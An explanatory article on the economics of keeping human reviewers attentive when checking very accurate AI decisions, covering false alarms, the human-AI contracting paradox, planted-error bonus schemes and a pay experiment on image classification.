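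False alarms are a much bigger problem for someone reviewing a very accurate AI than for a baggage screener. If the AI makes one error per 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches it but also overturns 1% of the AI's right answers fixes one decision and adds about ten wrong ones. Even the low false-alarm rates in the letter experiments would therefore make the team less accurate than the AI alone.

A false alarm at an airport usually leads to a few minutes of searching a bag. Planted errors are therefore best suited to settings where a reviewer's objection prompts a closer examination but doesn't by itself change the decision.

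Reviewers may also treat every error as a test. In the example above, 20 of the 21 errors they meet are planted. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no projected item. This is one reason they recommend continuing covert tests, in which the weapon stays in the bag.

### Why paying for accuracy stops working

Airports can use retraining and penalties to make screeners care about catching planted weapons. An employer could instead pay people for correct decisions, but this works less well as the AI improves.

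Suppose checking a case takes effort worth 1 to the reviewer and always reveals the right answer. Checking then raises accuracy by 1 − P(AI), so a bonus for each correct decision makes it worthwhile only when:

**bonus × (1 − P(AI)) ≥ 1**

The employer has to pay this bonus on every correct decision, including all those where the AI was right anyway. For 1,000 cases that the reviewer checks perfectly, the costs are:

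| AI's accuracy | Smallest bonus per correct decision | Errors corrected | Bonuses paid per error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Each time the AI's error rate falls by a factor of ten, the bonus rises tenfold and the cost of correcting one error rises a hundredfold.

Yin and colleagues prove that no accuracy-based pay scheme escapes this problem, and their proof also sets a minimum for how fast pay must grow as the AI's error rate, p, falls. With a simple bonus per correct answer, pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. For accuracy-based schemes in general, the proof guarantees only that pay grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. A better-designed scheme might therefore cost far less than the table suggests,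 though the theorem doesn't provide one.

The theorem also assumes that pay can't be negative. In the example, an employer could get the same effort by fining the reviewer 1,000 for each wrong decision, and a reviewer who checked everything would never pay the fine. Few people would accept such a contract, but the threat of losing a good job may have a similar effect. That threat depends on the employer finding out about the error, which may never happen.

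### The contracting paradox

Bastani and Cachon call this problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". A firm might choose a less reliable AI or let the AI work alone. It might also put off using advanced AI, according to Wharton's summary.

A simple example shows how each of these could happen. Suppose an uncorrected error costs a firm 5,000. Checking the AI's work on a case takes effort worth 1, doing the case by hand takes effort worth 3, and people who make the effort are always right. The firm can't see how hard anyone works, so it pays for accuracy. Its cost per case would be:

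- AI that errs once in 1,000 cases, with no reviewer: 5
- The same AI, with a reviewer who checks everything: about 1,000
- AI that errs half the time, with a reviewer who checks everything: 2
- No AI: 3

If the firm could see the reviewer's effort and pay for it directly, the best choice would be the good AI with a reviewer, at a cost of 1 per case. Since it can't, it does better with an AI that is wrong half the time, or with no AI if that is the only alternative to the good one. If an error cost 500 instead of 5,000, the cheapest choice would be to let the good AI work alone, at 0.5 per case.

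As in earlier examples where a weaker AI comes out ahead, this depends on human effort never failing.

### Paying for planted errors instead

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one they correct. In the example, if 2% of cases contain a planted error and the bonus is 50, checking a case earns 0.02 × 50 = 1 on average. That is just enough to make checking worthwhile, whether the AI errs once in 100 cases or once in a million. The firm pays about 1 per case, plus the cost of preparing the planted errors, and no longer has a reason to prefer a worse AI.

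In the simplest version of the model, where effort can vary, the reviewer's effort equals the planting rate times the bonus, regardless of the AI's accuracy.

Test questions reward checking only if the AI's advice on them is wrong. Many data-labelling companies mix in cases with known answers and pay people according to how they do on them. If the AI gives its usual advice on those cases, it is right on 99.9% of them too, so a reviewer can earn nearly all the money by copying it.

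Planted errors can make it affordable to keep people checking even when the checking isn't worth what it costs. With 20 planted errors per 1,000 cases, at 50 each, the firm pays 1,000. If the AI makes one real error in those cases, correcting it costs 1,000 and saves 5,000. If the AI errs only once in 10,000 cases, correcting the error costs 10,000 and saves the same 5,000. Once the error rate falls below one in 5,000, this firm should stop checking and let the AI decide alone.

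The scheme also fails if reviewers can recognise planted errors without checking the case. Suppose a third of the planted errors are obvious. Checking then earns only the bonuses for the other two thirds, worth 0.67 per case, which is too little to justify the effort. The reviewer would collect the easy bonuses and accept everything else. To get reviewers checking again, the firm would have to raise the bonus from 50 to 75 or make the planted errors more realistic.

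Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to get known errors to plant. The firm can alter the AI's answers, which is easy on a large scale but may produce unnatural mistakes. Or it can reuse the AI's real past mistakes that people corrected. These look natural by definition, but there are fewer new ones to collect as the AI improves, and old mistakes may not resemble those of a newer model.

The researchers tested their scheme only in simulations, which were based on an opinion survey and a protein dataset. Combining planted errors with a better choice of cases to label cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by 70% to 80%. But the simulated reviewers responded to the bonus exactly as the researchers assumed, so the results don't show whether real people would.

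### Paying people to solve cases themselves

Holstein and colleagues tested a bonus on real people, but paid it for solving cases correctly themselves, not for catching planted errors. The bonus was meant to cancel the effort discount in the acceptance rule. In their model, the bonus that exactly cancels it equals the effort divided by the person's chance of being right, regardless of how accurate the AI is. If effort is worth 1 and the person is right 90% of the time, the bonus is 1.11.

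The 180 participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each one they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or went to another screen to choose their own. The researchers assigned 60 people to each of three pay schemes:

- Standard pay: 6 pence for every correct answer.
- Flat bonus: 3 pence for every correct answer, plus 3 pence if the participant had chosen it themselves.
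- Targeted bonus: 3 pence for every correct answer, plus 6 pence if the participant had chosen it themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

| Result | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Right answers where the AI tends to beat people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
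| Right answers where they are about equal | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to answer themselves but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The flat bonus mostly changed which button people pressed. Some of the matching answers must be honest agreement, but participants also said they chose to "solve" photographs just to collect the bonus when they already agreed with the AI.

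The targeted bonus worked better, but the overall gain was only one percentage point. Holstein and colleagues report this gain as highly significant, although a difference of 0.09 standard deviations between two groups of 60 people normally wouldn't be. The larger gains on particular kinds of photograph are also hard to reconcile with the total. There were ten photographs of each kind, so the total for the targeted bonus should equal the average of its three figures, but that average is 68% and the reported total is 65.3%.

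People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly and reported a higher mental load. Multiplying the averages gives about 15.4 right answers in five minutes for this group, compared with 16.3 under standard pay. An employer with a fixed number of cases might accept that, but one with a backlog probably wouldn't.

A bonus that depends on low AI confidence gives people no reason to check answers that the AI gets wrong with high confidence. Planted errors could cover those answers too, since the organisation decides where to put them. Combining planted errors with bonuses might also work better than bonuses alone. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when they earned more for finding them, but that how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than the size of the reward.
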